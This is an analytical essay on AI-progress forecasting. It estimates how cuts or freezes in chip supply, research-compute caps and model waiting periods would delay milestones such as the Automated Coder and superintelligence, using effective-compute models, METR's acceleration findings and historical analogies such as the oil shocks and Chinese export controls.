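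These figures suggest that larger training runs explain less of the recent progress than they did of the progress from the LSTM to the models of 2023. The figures are not conclusive, because 10^26 is an upper limit and training compute could have grown severalfold below it. Kaplan also says that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. If outsiders overestimated training compute mainly for recent models, their estimates of algorithmic progress are too low.

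Training runs of this size would be fairly easy to continue during a chip shortage. At typical efficiency, 10^26 operations take three months on about 32,000 H100s, which is around 2% of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Research is more vulnerable to a shortage. Although each published discovery seems to have needed little compute, Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A lab could therefore have enough chips to train its next model but find fewer ways to improve the one after that.

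## How a model should count compute that was already spent

A lab that suddenly loses most of its chips still has the AI models it trained on them. Forecasters need a rule for counting that earlier training in their timeline models, and under some assumptions the choice of rule changes the estimated slowdown tenfold. Under the most realistic rule, a lab left with a tenth of its compute would progress about six times more slowly than one that kept all its chips but received no new ones.

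### Two ways to enter a tenfold cut

Davidson's takeoff model, GATE and the AI Futures Model all calculate effective compute by multiplying the total training compute used so far by today's algorithmic efficiency. A sudden cut in chip supply reduces how much compute a lab can use each year afterwards, but it doesn't change the total already used, and the yearly rate isn't in the formula. A forecaster therefore has to translate the cut into a change in the total, and both obvious ways of doing so give wrong results.

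Shrinking the total compute already spent overstates the slowdown, because labs keep their trained models, can train them further, and can use them to help with research. Dividing the total by ten, for example, makes effective compute fall tenfold overnight, as if the lab had deleted its best models and had to retrain them on a smaller budget. Davidson's best guess, in a report for Open Philanthropy, is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. A tenfold fall would undo a quarter of the doublings between the two.

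The alternative is to keep the old total and let it grow at a tenth of its former rate. Every new algorithm then multiplies the whole total, including compute the lab spent years before the algorithm was discovered. Since software provides most of the growth in effective compute, the cut would then slow progress by only about half or less, before counting any slowdown in research. This understates the slowdown, because a lab has to train with a new algorithm to benefit from it, and after the cut it has only a tenth as much compute to spend.

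Past data can't show which rule is right. When compute and efficiency both grow steadily, the rules' results differ only by a constant factor, which disappears when forecasters measure growth from a base year. Better capability thresholds don't help. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a second method for setting the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. But the data on that speed-up, like METR's time horizons, come from years when compute was growing fast.

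### Adding up training year by year

A modified version of the AI Futures Model avoids both errors by valuing each unit of training compute at the efficiency labs had when they spent it. If T is the training compute a lab uses per year, effective compute grows as

dE/dt = T × A

A better algorithm makes only later training more effective. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute at an efficiency of 1, then loses 90% of its chips and uses 10 units the next year at an efficiency of 4. Its total effective compute is 100 × 1 + 10 × 4 = 140. A model that applied the new efficiency to all 110 units would get 440. If it also cut the earlier 100 units by 90% to match the chip loss, it would get (10 + 10) × 4 = 80, which is less than the lab had before the loss, despite another year of training with a better algorithm.

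The rule also determines how the pace of progress changes after a cut. Let G be the growth rate of effective compute, which equals T × A / E. It changes as

dG/dt = G × (gT + gA − G)

where gT and gA are the growth rates of yearly training compute and of efficiency (continuously compounded). At the moment of a tenfold cut, T falls tenfold while A and E stay the same, so G falls by the full factor of ten. If the lab gets no new chips, gT is zero. But its researchers keep finding better algorithms, so gA is still positive and for a while exceeds G. Each year's training then becomes more valuable relative to what the lab has already accumulated, and the pace partly recovers.

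The size of the recovery depends on how much the cut slows research. At the AI Futures Model's elasticity of 0.4, the cut reduces research effort by a factor of 2.5. The times below apply that figure to the running example, with β (how quickly ideas get harder to find) set to 1. Compute and staff stay constant in every column.

| Gain in effective compute | No cut (years) | Cut, old total kept (years) | Cut, counted year by year (years) | Cut, old total shrunk (years) |
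|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 16-fold | 2.2 | 10.2 | 12.3 | 13.2 |
| 100-fold | 6.5 | 31.7 | 34.1 | 34.8 |

The calculation leaves out AI researchers, so the ratios are more meaningful than the number of years. When compute is counted year by year, the first doubling takes about seven times as long as it would without the cut, and a 100-fold gain takes about five times as long.

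The three rules give answers that differ by a factor of three for the first doubling. The answers converge later because, with only human researchers, software progress slows so much that the lab eventually does most of its training after the cut, and the compute it spent before the cut hardly matters.

### The size of the lasting slowdown

The long-run slowdown, N, follows from comparing the lab after the cut with a lab that kept all its chips but also gets no new ones. The comparison has to be at the same level of effective compute, which the lab with fewer chips reaches later. It will have done less training by then, so it must have better algorithms to make up for it. If its algorithms are q times as efficient and it has a tenth of the training compute, it adds effective compute more slowly by a factor of

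N = 10 / q

In the long run q settles at a constant value, which requires the smaller lab's efficiency to grow N times more slowly as well. Two things slow it down. Research effort is lower by a factor m, and because the lab's algorithms are already q times better, further improvements are q^β times harder to find. This gives a second expression for the slowdown:

N = m × q^β

Setting the two equal gives q = (10/m)^(1/(1+β)), and therefore

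N = m^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β))

With m = 2.5 and β = 1, q is 2 and N is 5. The growth equations give the same answer. When β is 1 and research effort is constant, effective compute eventually grows in proportion to training compute × research effort × time². The cut divides the product of training compute and research effort by 10 × 2.5 = 25, so reaching any distant level of effective compute takes √25 = 5 times as long.

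The formula also gives sensible results at its limits. If ideas barely get harder to find (β near 0), the lab can make up for its missing training compute with better algorithms, and only the slowdown in research remains, so N approaches m. If ideas get harder to find very quickly (large β), the lab can't build much of a lead in algorithms, and N approaches 10.

| Fall in research effort (m) | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
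|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 4.2-fold | 4.2 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| 10-fold | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The top left entry is equivalent to algorithms improving on a fixed schedule. In that case, the cut causes a one-off delay but no lasting slowdown. The delay equals the time algorithms take to improve tenfold, about 1.7 years in the running example.

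The derivation still works if research effort rises as AI becomes more capable, provided the cut lowers that effort by the same factor at every level of capability. The choice of accounting rule matters much more once AI greatly speeds up research, because software may then improve so fast that total training compute hardly changes while capability rises many times over. If the forecaster keeps the old total, the lab needs no better algorithms than before to reach a given capability, and N is m, or 2.5. If the forecaster shrinks the total, the lab needs algorithms ten times better, and N is m × 10^β, or 25. Counting year by year still gives an N of 5.

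### What the simulations found

In simulations with the modified AI Futures Model, which sampled each parameter from its forecasters' ranges, a tenfold cut in compute caused a median slowdown of about six times, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. The cut applied equally to experiments, final training runs and the compute that runs AI researchers. With every parameter at its median, the slowdown ranged from 5.2 to about 6 times, depending on how capable AI was when the cut came. In simulations where the cut came two years before the Automated Coder, the median slowdown was about five times. It was probably somewhat smaller because human researchers do more of the work at that stage.

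Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress, which affects N through β. If algorithms have improved quickly for a given growth in research effort, ideas must be getting harder to find only slowly, so a lab that loses chips can make up more of the loss with better algorithms. In the running example, with an elasticity of 0.4 and compute supplying 70% of the growth in research effort, fourfold software progress a year implies a β of about 0.57 and an N of about 4.1. Tenfold progress would lower N to about 3.6, and twofold progress would raise it to about 5.2.

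The other important parameter is the elasticity of research effort with respect to experiment compute. If researchers can't easily replace missing chips, research effort could fall 4.2-fold instead of 2.5-fold, and N would rise from 4.1 to about 5.8. That is close to the simulated median, although the running example's growth rates differ from the model's.

### Training that has to start again

The modified model treats AI development as one continuous training run, which favours the lab that lost its chips. Labs sometimes train a new model from scratch, for example to change the architecture, and the new model has to accumulate its effective compute from zero. In the running example, a lab that restarted straight after the cut would need about 2.2 years to get back to its old level, while a lab that restarted with all its chips would need less than four months. For this reason, a real tenfold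 cut would probably slow progress somewhat more than the simulations suggest.

The strict year-by-year rule is also biased, but in the other direction, because some new methods raise the value of old training. A lab can apply a better post-training method to an existing model without repeating its pretraining, or use the model's outputs to train a successor. The correct accounting therefore lies between counting old compute at its original efficiency and revaluing all of it with each discovery. It is probably closer to the first for architecture changes and to the second for post-training improvements. Nobody seems to have measured the balance, so the sixfold figure could be too high or too low.

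### Slower than what?

The sixfold slowdown is relative to a lab whose compute is frozen, whereas most published forecasts assume that compute keeps growing. According to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), the AI Futures Model projects growth of about 180% a year, or 2.8-fold. Multiplying the time remaining in such a forecast by six would leave out the delay caused by the freeze itself. In the running example, a 16-fold gain in effective compute takes 1 year with normal growth, 2.2 years with compute frozen and 12.3 years with compute cut tenfold and frozen. Progress with both the cut and the freeze is about six times slower than with the freeze alone, and about 12 times slower than with normal growth.

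A lasting slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones. At a sixfold slowdown, a milestone that was two years away with compute frozen takes 12 years, while one that was two months away takes a year. Similarly, in one forum user's simulation, military strikes that removed 90% of the leading lab's present and future compute and damaged the chip supply chain delayed superintelligence by about 7.5 years, but by only about six months if training was almost finished when they hit.

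If compute starts growing again after the cut, the delay stops increasing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a deliberate cut of this kind. AI companies would cap the share of their compute used to make AI more capable, including experiments, training and the AI systems that help with both. The rest would go to customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

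That estimate roughly matches the simpler delay formula. Larsen and Dean's illustrative breakdown of a company's compute gives 64% to capabilities research, so a 15% cap would cut that compute a little more than fourfold. If total compute kept growing 2.8-fold a year, the compute allowed under the cap would reach the old level in about 1.4 years, and distant milestones would be late by at most that much. The breakdown is not data from a real company, and Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

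The choice of rule also matters less in a two-year standstill, because labs keep their chips and compute growth later returns to normal. The running example's earlier delays assume that training compute follows the number of chips a lab has, as if each model were trained from scratch on current hardware. Counting compute year by year gives the same delays for distant milestones but shorter ones for near milestones, because labs keep adding to what they have already trained. If algorithms improve on a fixed schedule, a milestone that was one year away when the shock began arrives about six months late instead of a year late. If experiments are the only research input, its delay falls from about 1.8 years to 1.1.

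## When AI systems do the research

Once AI systems do much of the research, a lab that loses chips also loses researchers, because those systems run on the same chips as experiments. But if better AI speeds up research enough, software could improve ever faster without any new hardware. In the running example, if AI does all the research, the two-year standstill delays progress by 0.9 to 1.9 years, depending on how strong this feedback is.

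### How the loop works

Davidson's takeoff model, GATE and the AI Futures Model contain the same feedback loop. Effective compute determines how much research AI can do, more research raises algorithmic efficiency, and higher efficiency raises effective compute.

Davidson's model and GATE divide research and development into many tasks. According to the AI Futures Project, both forecast how much effective compute AI needs to automate a fifth of the tasks and to automate all of them. Between those points, AI takes over more tasks as effective compute grows. The amount of research done depends on the share of automated tasks, the compute for experiments and the compute that runs the AI workers. A semi-endogenous equation then converts that research into software progress. Both models continue past full automation, but neither team claims to describe that period well.

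The AI Futures Model follows the same loop but separates two research skills, writing code and choosing experiments. In a chip shortage, faster coding is of little use to a lab that can't run more experiments, but choosing better experiments lets it learn more from each one.

### From coding to better algorithms

The chain in the AI Futures Model starts with coding labour. As effective compute grows, AI automates a larger share of coding tasks, along an S-shaped curve. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so those that still need humans limit the gain from automating the rest. Adding coders in parallel also has diminishing returns. By default, a hundred times as much coding labour helps only as much as making the original coders ten times faster.

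Coding labour and experiment compute then combine to produce experiment throughput, the amount of experimental work the lab gets done. The model uses a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function in which the two are mild complements, with a median ρ of about −0.16. If the stock of chips is constant, more coding labour can therefore raise throughput only up to a limit. In one forecaster's version, unlimited coding labour would raise research effort no more than 15-fold, though the forecasters consider limits from twofold to 200-fold possible.

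The next quantity is research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. In the original settings, the best researchers (about one in a thousand) get 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as a typical researcher. AI taste improves as effective compute grows, and AI replaces the human researchers whose taste it exceeds. This has little effect at first, because AI replaces only the weakest researchers. The gain grows once AI taste exceeds that of the best humans.

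Research effort (R) is the product of the two:

R = experiment throughput × research taste

The Jones equation, with λ set to 1, converts this effort into software progress. Higher efficiency raises effective compute, which automates more coding and improves AI taste, and the loop starts again.

The forecasters divide progress into three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder. The second ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researchers' taste and makes human AI researchers unnecessary. In the third, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence, which they define as AI that, at almost every cognitive task, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed a typical professional.

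Until August 2026, the simulated loop had no delay between finding a better algorithm and using it. Lifland and colleagues then added the training run that a lab needs to apply its discoveries, which lowered the estimated probability of very fast progress after the Automated Coder. A chip shortage can now slow the loop both when a lab looks for new algorithms and when it trains models with them.

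### AI researchers need chips too

Human researchers can still read, think and plan after their lab loses its chips, but AI researchers need chips to do any of this. Parrack (2026) makes the same point in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, noting that countries with more compute can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments in parallel.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. With an elasticity of 0.4 for experiment compute, a fivefold cut makes research about 1.9 times slower if humans do all of it. Now suppose AI does all of it, and research effort also has an elasticity of 0.4 with respect to the number of AI researchers. If the cut affects experiments and AI researchers equally, the slowdown is

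5^(0.4 + 0.4) ≈ 3.6

The second elasticity is a guess because no lab has measured it. It is probably well below 1 because AI researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. A fifth as many would therefore do more than a fifth of the work. Even so, research becomes nearly twice as sensitive to the cut. The roughly sixfold slowdown in simulations of a tenfold cut also includes this loss of AI researchers.

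A standstill doesn't reduce the number of AI researchers in this way, because the lab keeps all its chips. As the shortage goes on, better algorithms can even let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones.

### Acceleration without new chips

Whether software can accelerate on constant chips depends on which changes faster, the ability of AI researchers or the difficulty of the research. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of effective compute raises research effort by m doublings. If the chip stock is constant, effective compute grows only through algorithmic efficiency, so research effort is proportional to A^m. The Jones equation then gives this growth rate for efficiency:

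g = k × A^(m − β)

If m is greater than β, software progress speeds up as algorithms improve, even though the lab gets no new chips. This is called a software-only acceleration or a software intelligence explosion. If m is less than β, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them, and progress slows. If m equals β, efficiency grows at a steady rate.

By the same equation, each doubling of research effort takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if β is less than m and slows down if β is greater than m.

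The AI Futures Project applies a strict version of this test, in which only research taste improves, with no extra coding labour or compute. In the median case of its December 2025 model, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so better taste alone doesn't cause an acceleration. In the simplified equation, that corresponds to a β about 1.26 times m. But the parameters are so uncertain that each doubling is faster than the last in 38% of simulations, and takes less than about 70% as long in 17%.

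The table shows how long a thousandfold gain in effective compute would take in the running example if AI did all the research from the start. As before, β is 1, and compute and algorithms each grow fourfold a year at first. Research effort has an elasticity of 0.8 with respect to chips, as in the fivefold cut.

| Feedback strength (m) | Normal chip growth (years) | Two-year standstill (years) | Delay (years) | No new chips ever (years) |
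|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 10.8 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

A standstill in chip deliveries can cause a long delay even when software can accelerate by itself. At an m of 1.2, the gain arrives 1.6 years late because new chips would have made the feedback loop much faster. The delay falls sharply only when the feedback is strong enough to produce the whole gain before deliveries resume, as it is at an m of 1.5.

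The last column shows how much the condition matters in a long shortage. Under a permanent standstill, the thousandfold gain takes almost 11 years if m is slightly below β, but less than three if m is slightly above it. Nobody can measure either parameter precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

The calculation leaves out retraining time and any upper limit on algorithmic efficiency, so its shortest times are probably too short. It also treats m as constant, although AI might get better at some parts of research much sooner than at others.

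### Reasons to doubt the acceleration

More AI labour could soon stop helping if the number of chips stays constant, because even excellent researchers need to run experiments. In the AI Futures Model, research can still accelerate because better research taste makes each experiment more valuable, even if the lab can run only a few.

ronbodkin questions whether AI taste will improve evenly. In this variant of the AI Futures Model, research has three steps. A lab tests ideas in small experiments, tries the best one at scale, and then finds out whether the higher score reflects something useful. AI can practise predicting which small results will hold up at scale, because the larger run soon gives an answer. It is much harder to train AI to judge whether the score measures the right thing, since the answer may come only from real use.

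The variant therefore assumes that this second kind of judgement improves by half a standard deviation for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, compared with three standard deviations for the first kind. Under this assumption, AI can do nearly all white-collar work by February 2029. If both kinds improve at the faster rate, the date is June 2027. The slower rate has not been measured, but the 20-month difference shows how much the date depends on skills that existing tests barely cover.

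The AI Futures Project's forecasters disagree about whether the model's forecast of AI progress is too fast or too slow. In December 2025, Eli Lifland set a later date for the Automated Coder than the model's, partly because a shortage of training data could slow progress. But he raised the chance of fast progress after that milestone, partly because labs could turn to research that needs less compute.

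### Why the date of the shock matters

A standstill does the most damage when very capable AI is still far away, because the missing chips accumulate over time. In runs of the AI Futures Model with one forecaster's settings, compute growth stops permanently at different dates:

| Compute growth | Automated Coder | From Automated Coder to superintelligence | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | 2030 | 1.33 years | 2031 |
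| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years | After 2044 |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years | About 2035 |

If growth stops in 2029 instead of 2027, most of the chips needed to reach the Automated Coder milestone are already in place, and the delay falls from nine years to about one.

Stopping compute growth in 2029 triples the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, which arrives almost four years late in total. Once the Automated Coder exists, the lab has as much coding labour as it can use, so experiment compute is the main limit, and the lab never gets the chips that would have eased it. A forecast that ends at the Automated Coder would therefore miss most of the delay.

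These runs probably understate the delay after the Automated Coder a little, because their baseline doesn't let AI speed up chip design and production. With a working chip industry, AI could help expand the hardware supply during this period, and the standstill would prevent that.

A July 2026 forum simulation of large compute losses shows the same pattern, with delays of about 7.5 years for early losses and six months for late ones. When the loss comes in the last year before superintelligence, no scenario causes a delay of more than three years. The simulation uses the AI Futures Project's model of software progress, so it isn't independent evidence that the loop works this way.

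Even with the feedback loop, if chip growth stops and then returns to normal, the AI delay still can't exceed the hardware delay.

### Interruptions that leave research running

Pausing a training run delays AI progress much less than a chip shock does, because the lab can keep testing ideas with its existing models and start the later run with better algorithms. In late 2026, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

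Waiting periods have a larger effect. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model in their own research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the effect on superintelligence with the AI Futures Project's latest model. Lifland estimated the effect on two earlier milestones.

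| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The wait slows the loop but doesn't stop it, because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. But the wait applies to every new model, so its effect builds up, and a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by more than 120 days. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait generously assume that labs adopt it in January 2027 and apply it to every small improvement.

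A cut in research compute slows progress much more. Larsen and Dean estimate that their proposed 15% cap would slow it by about a year. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) notes that such a cap slows research immediately, while the benefits of a waiting period come over the longer term.

A chip shock that causes a level drop acts like the cap in these results, because the lab loses experiments and AI researchers at once. A standstill acts more slowly, but it also leaves the lab with less research compute than normal growth would. If a model represents either shock only as a late training run, it could show a delay of a few days when the true delay is a year or more.

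### Forecasts after METR's report

The loop has become more important because AI already seems to be speeding up research. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup.

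*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Lorica reports that estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The estimate was 1.4 times when the comparison included models from other labs. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind its conclusions.

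If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have increased research labour much more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling in three steps, shown below with the running example's numbers.

- Effective compute normally grows by four doublings a year, two from chips and two from algorithms. If total growth rises to eight doublings while chips still provide two, algorithms must provide six, three times as many as before. Cotra's own range is two to three times.
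- Finding those algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally and experiment compute doesn't grow any faster, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, which gives four to nine times.
- Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is that AI now multiplies research labour about tenfold.

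Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, surprisingly close to the tenfold figure, although such reports could be too optimistic. The tenfold figure describes researchers who do everything ten times faster, which would help much more than hiring ten times as many people.

In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's findings to revise their forecasts. They estimate that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it has historically. In their previous update, less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%, even under the most aggressive set of assumptions. They all now expect AI to match the best human researchers and fully automate AI research in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

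The forecast depends on more than the feedback loop. Extending the recent improvement in research taste, with no further acceleration, gives a date of July or September 2027. Several other simple methods give dates from late 2027 to mid-2028. The full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up.

This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because several of the methods use data from Anthropic and the METR report influenced the forecasters more than anything else. The forecasters published quickly, warned of possible errors, and couldn't establish why their earlier model had underestimated the speed-up. Still, the simpler methods all predict full research automation within about a year and a half, which changes the estimated effect of a chip shock.

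### A shock that starts now

If the November forecast is right, a standstill in compute growth that starts now would probably delay full automation of AI research by about a year, from 2027 to 2028. This estimate is based on the model run that stops compute growth in 2029, because that standstill also begins about a year before its milestone. The run that stops growth at the start of 2027 is a worse guide, because the Automated Coder was then still three years away, which led to a nine-year delay.

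The effect on later milestones could be larger. If chip deliveries resumed after two years and then grew normally, the delay would be at most two years. If they didn't resume, the outcome would depend mainly on whether AI could speed up its own research using existing chips. In the AI Futures Model's earlier simulations, the fastest kind of acceleration, in which each doubling takes at most about 70% as long as the last, occurred in 17% of all simulations but in 35% of those that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. The rapid recent progress is therefore some evidence that software progress could keep accelerating through a chip shortage.

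A level drop would probably do more immediate harm now than a few years ago. If Cotra's estimate is right, most of Anthropic's effective research labour already depends on AI. If labour and experiments matter equally, losing the whole tenfold gain in labour would make research about three times slower, even if the lab kept all its experiment compute.

If ronbodkin's doubts are right, AI will take longer to automate research and the longer delays apply. A standstill would have more time to take effect before AI could do all of the research, and human researchers would still have to judge which results were useful.

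## How developers adapt when chips are scarce

The estimates so far assume that labs keep dividing their chips the same way and working on the same kinds of ideas. In a real shortage they would probably change both. In the running example, a lab that halved its service to customers could shorten the 1.7-year delay by about three months. A government that gave one lab most of a country's chips could shorten that lab's delay by about a year. Scarcity would also push researchers to look for methods that save compute, but it is hard to know how much they would find. Chinese developers have worked with fewer chips for years and are only months behind their better-supplied rivals, although they have been able to learn from those rivals.

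### Moving chips from customers to research

The gain from turning customers away depends on how many chips they were using. At OpenAI in 2024, halving inference would have freed about $0.9 billion of computing, enough for 20% more experiments.

By 2025, inference took about half of OpenAI's compute. Suppose a lab with 100 units of compute uses 50 for inference, 45 for experiments and 5 for final training runs. Halving inference compute frees 25 units. If they all go to experiments, experiment compute rises by 56%, from 45 to 70 units.

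| Split before the change | Cut in inference | Gain in experiment compute | Gain in research effort (elasticity 0.4) | Equivalent months of normal compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in 2024 | Half | 20% | 8% | 1.6 |
| OpenAI in 2024 | All | 40% | 14% | 2.9 |
| Half inference, as in 2025 | Half | 56% | 19% | 3.8 |
| Half inference, as in 2025 | All | 111% | 35% | 6.5 |

Even a lab that stopped serving customers completely would make up for only about six months of missing chip growth. If a lab halved inference and spread the freed 25 units evenly over experiments and training, both would grow by half. That is worth 3.5 months of hardware growth and cuts the delay for distant milestones from 1.7 years to about 1.45. If the lab returns those chips to inference when deliveries resume, the delay drifts back towards 1.7 years.

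The gain is larger if AI systems do the research, because the freed chips can also run more of those systems. A 50% increase in research compute raises research effort by 38% at the combined elasticity of 0.8 used earlier for that case, compared with 18% at an elasticity of 0.4.

The main cost of turning customers away is lost revenue. Research spending is the main reason AI companies don't yet make a profit, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A lab that turned customers away would therefore need even more money from investors, who might already have been frightened by a war. This would matter little at first, since the lab couldn't buy many chips during the shortage anyway, but it would need money for large orders when deliveries resumed. If a lack of funds held up its recovery by 3.5 months, it would lose everything it had gained. A lab could reduce this risk by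 cutting off free users first and charging the remaining customers more.

Staff cuts could also cancel the gain. With the exponents from the OpenAI analysis (0.33 for compute and 0.67 for labour), 56% more experiment compute raises research effort by about 16%, and losing a fifth of the researchers would cancel that increase. With the AI Futures Model's parameters, where extra staff add much less, the lab would have to lose about half its researchers to cancel the gain. If the first set of exponents is right, a lab would do better to protect its researchers' salaries than its experiments, but the evidence doesn't show which set is better.

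### Giving one lab a country's chips

A government could go much further and take chips from other companies to give to the leading developer. The July 2026 forum simulation of strikes on AI compute includes a response in which the government gives that developer 90% of the country's surviving AI compute in the month of the attack, and 90% of everything the country adds later. The developer also stops serving customers, who had been using 37% of its compute. Together, these steps nearly cancel the delay even when the strikes hit both data centres and chip factories. When the strikes hit only the supply chain, the leading developer can end up with more compute than it would have had without an attack.

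A simple calculation, separate from the simulation, shows why the effect is so large. Suppose the leading lab starts with a quarter of the country's compute and uses 63% of it for research and training, which is about 16% of the national total. Raising that share to 90% would multiply the lab's research compute by 5.7, enough to offset the loss of 82% of the country's chips. If the lab started with half of the national compute, the multiplier would be only 2.9, enough to offset a loss of 65%.

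In the running example, where the existing chips survive, a 5.7-fold increase in research compute equals 15 months of normal growth. For the first 15 months of the standstill, the lab would have more research compute than it would have had without the shock. Its delay for distant milestones would fall from 1.7 years to about 0.6 if it kept its larger share of the chips afterwards.

These results depend on some generous assumptions. The simulated government pays whatever it takes to keep building data centres on schedule, though the simulation's author expects investors and insurers would hesitate to fund new ones after an attack. The chips would also be of different makes and spread across many places. A lab might need months to adapt its software to them, and scattered chips are easier to use for experiments than for one large training run.

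Concentration also shuts down the leading lab's rivals, so the lab can no longer copy their discoveries. Moving the rivals' researchers to the leading lab would recover some of the loss, but a single organisation might try fewer approaches.

The comparison is also flawed because a government could concentrate its chips without any shock, and the leading lab would then progress faster than in the original forecast. The small delay in the simulation therefore combines the damage from the strikes with the benefit of a policy that was already available. That delay is still the right estimate for a forecaster if only an attack would persuade the government to concentrate its chips.

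### What the oil shocks suggest

Economists since John Hicks in 1932 have argued that when an input becomes expensive, inventors put more effort into using less of it. This effect is now called induced innovation or directed technical change. In a chip shortage, it would mean moving researchers from other work, such as new product features, to algorithms that need less compute.

The oil shocks of the 1970s are a well-studied example. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2012), in *Energy-Saving Technical Change*, analysed the US economy from 1949 to 2009. They used a CES function, like the one for compute and researchers, whose two inputs were fossil energy and a combination of capital and labour. Each input had its own efficiency multiplier that could change each year.

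Within a year, firms could hardly replace energy with more machines or workers. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 0.004, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the efficiency of energy use, which had grown by 0.15% a year before 1973, grew by 2.44% a year afterwards. It grew fastest from 1973 to 1981, at 3.69% a year, then slowed to 1.80% as energy prices fell and sped up again when prices rose.

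Faster energy saving seems to have had a cost. Over the medium term, the two growth rates (in per cent a year) were related by

energy-saving growth = 2.26 − 1.23 × capital- and labour-saving growth

Hassler and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the economy has limited research capacity, so more work on saving energy leaves less for everything else. The published version, *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (2021), again finds very little substitution in the short run but a significant amount in the long run, through innovation.

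Because the elasticity is so close to zero, their measure of energy-saving technology is almost the same as output per unit of fossil energy, so it would rise even without new inventions if the economy moved from steelmaking to services. The timing of the rise and the response to later price changes still make induced innovation a good explanation for at least part of it.

A chip shortage would probably have an effect in the same direction, but a smaller one. Fossil energy cost only about 3% of US national income in 1949, and its share fell somewhat before the first oil shock, so firms had little reason to save it. AI labs already spend billions on compute and work hard to save it, so they have neglected fewer ways to use less.

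An engineer in 1975 could also design a more efficient furnace without burning much oil, whereas research on saving compute uses compute. The oil shocks also led to decades of innovation, while the shortage in the running example lasts two years. Over such a short period, the finding of almost no substitution may be more relevant, although AI researchers can test and adopt an idea much faster than a factory can replace its machinery.

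In the running example, each extra doubling of algorithmic efficiency would be worth three months of normal progress. To offset the whole 1.7-year delay, labs would need almost seven extra doublings, or roughly a 110-fold improvement beyond what they would have found anyway.

### Chinese developers under export controls

The closest real case is China, where US export controls have restricted access to advanced AI chips since 2022. The best-known result is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024. Its final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a weaker version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. According to Josephson, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, about 11 times as many. DeepSeek saved compute with a mixture-of-experts design, a form of attention that uses less memory, and lower-precision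 arithmetic for part of the training.

This doesn't mean that scarcity made DeepSeek 11 times more efficient. Llama 3.1 was five months older, and software progress of fourfold to tenfold a year would explain a factor of about two. Meta also chose a design that uses the whole network for every piece of text, which was not the most efficient option. Both figures leave out the experiments that came before the final run, and a chip shortage would restrict those experiments most.

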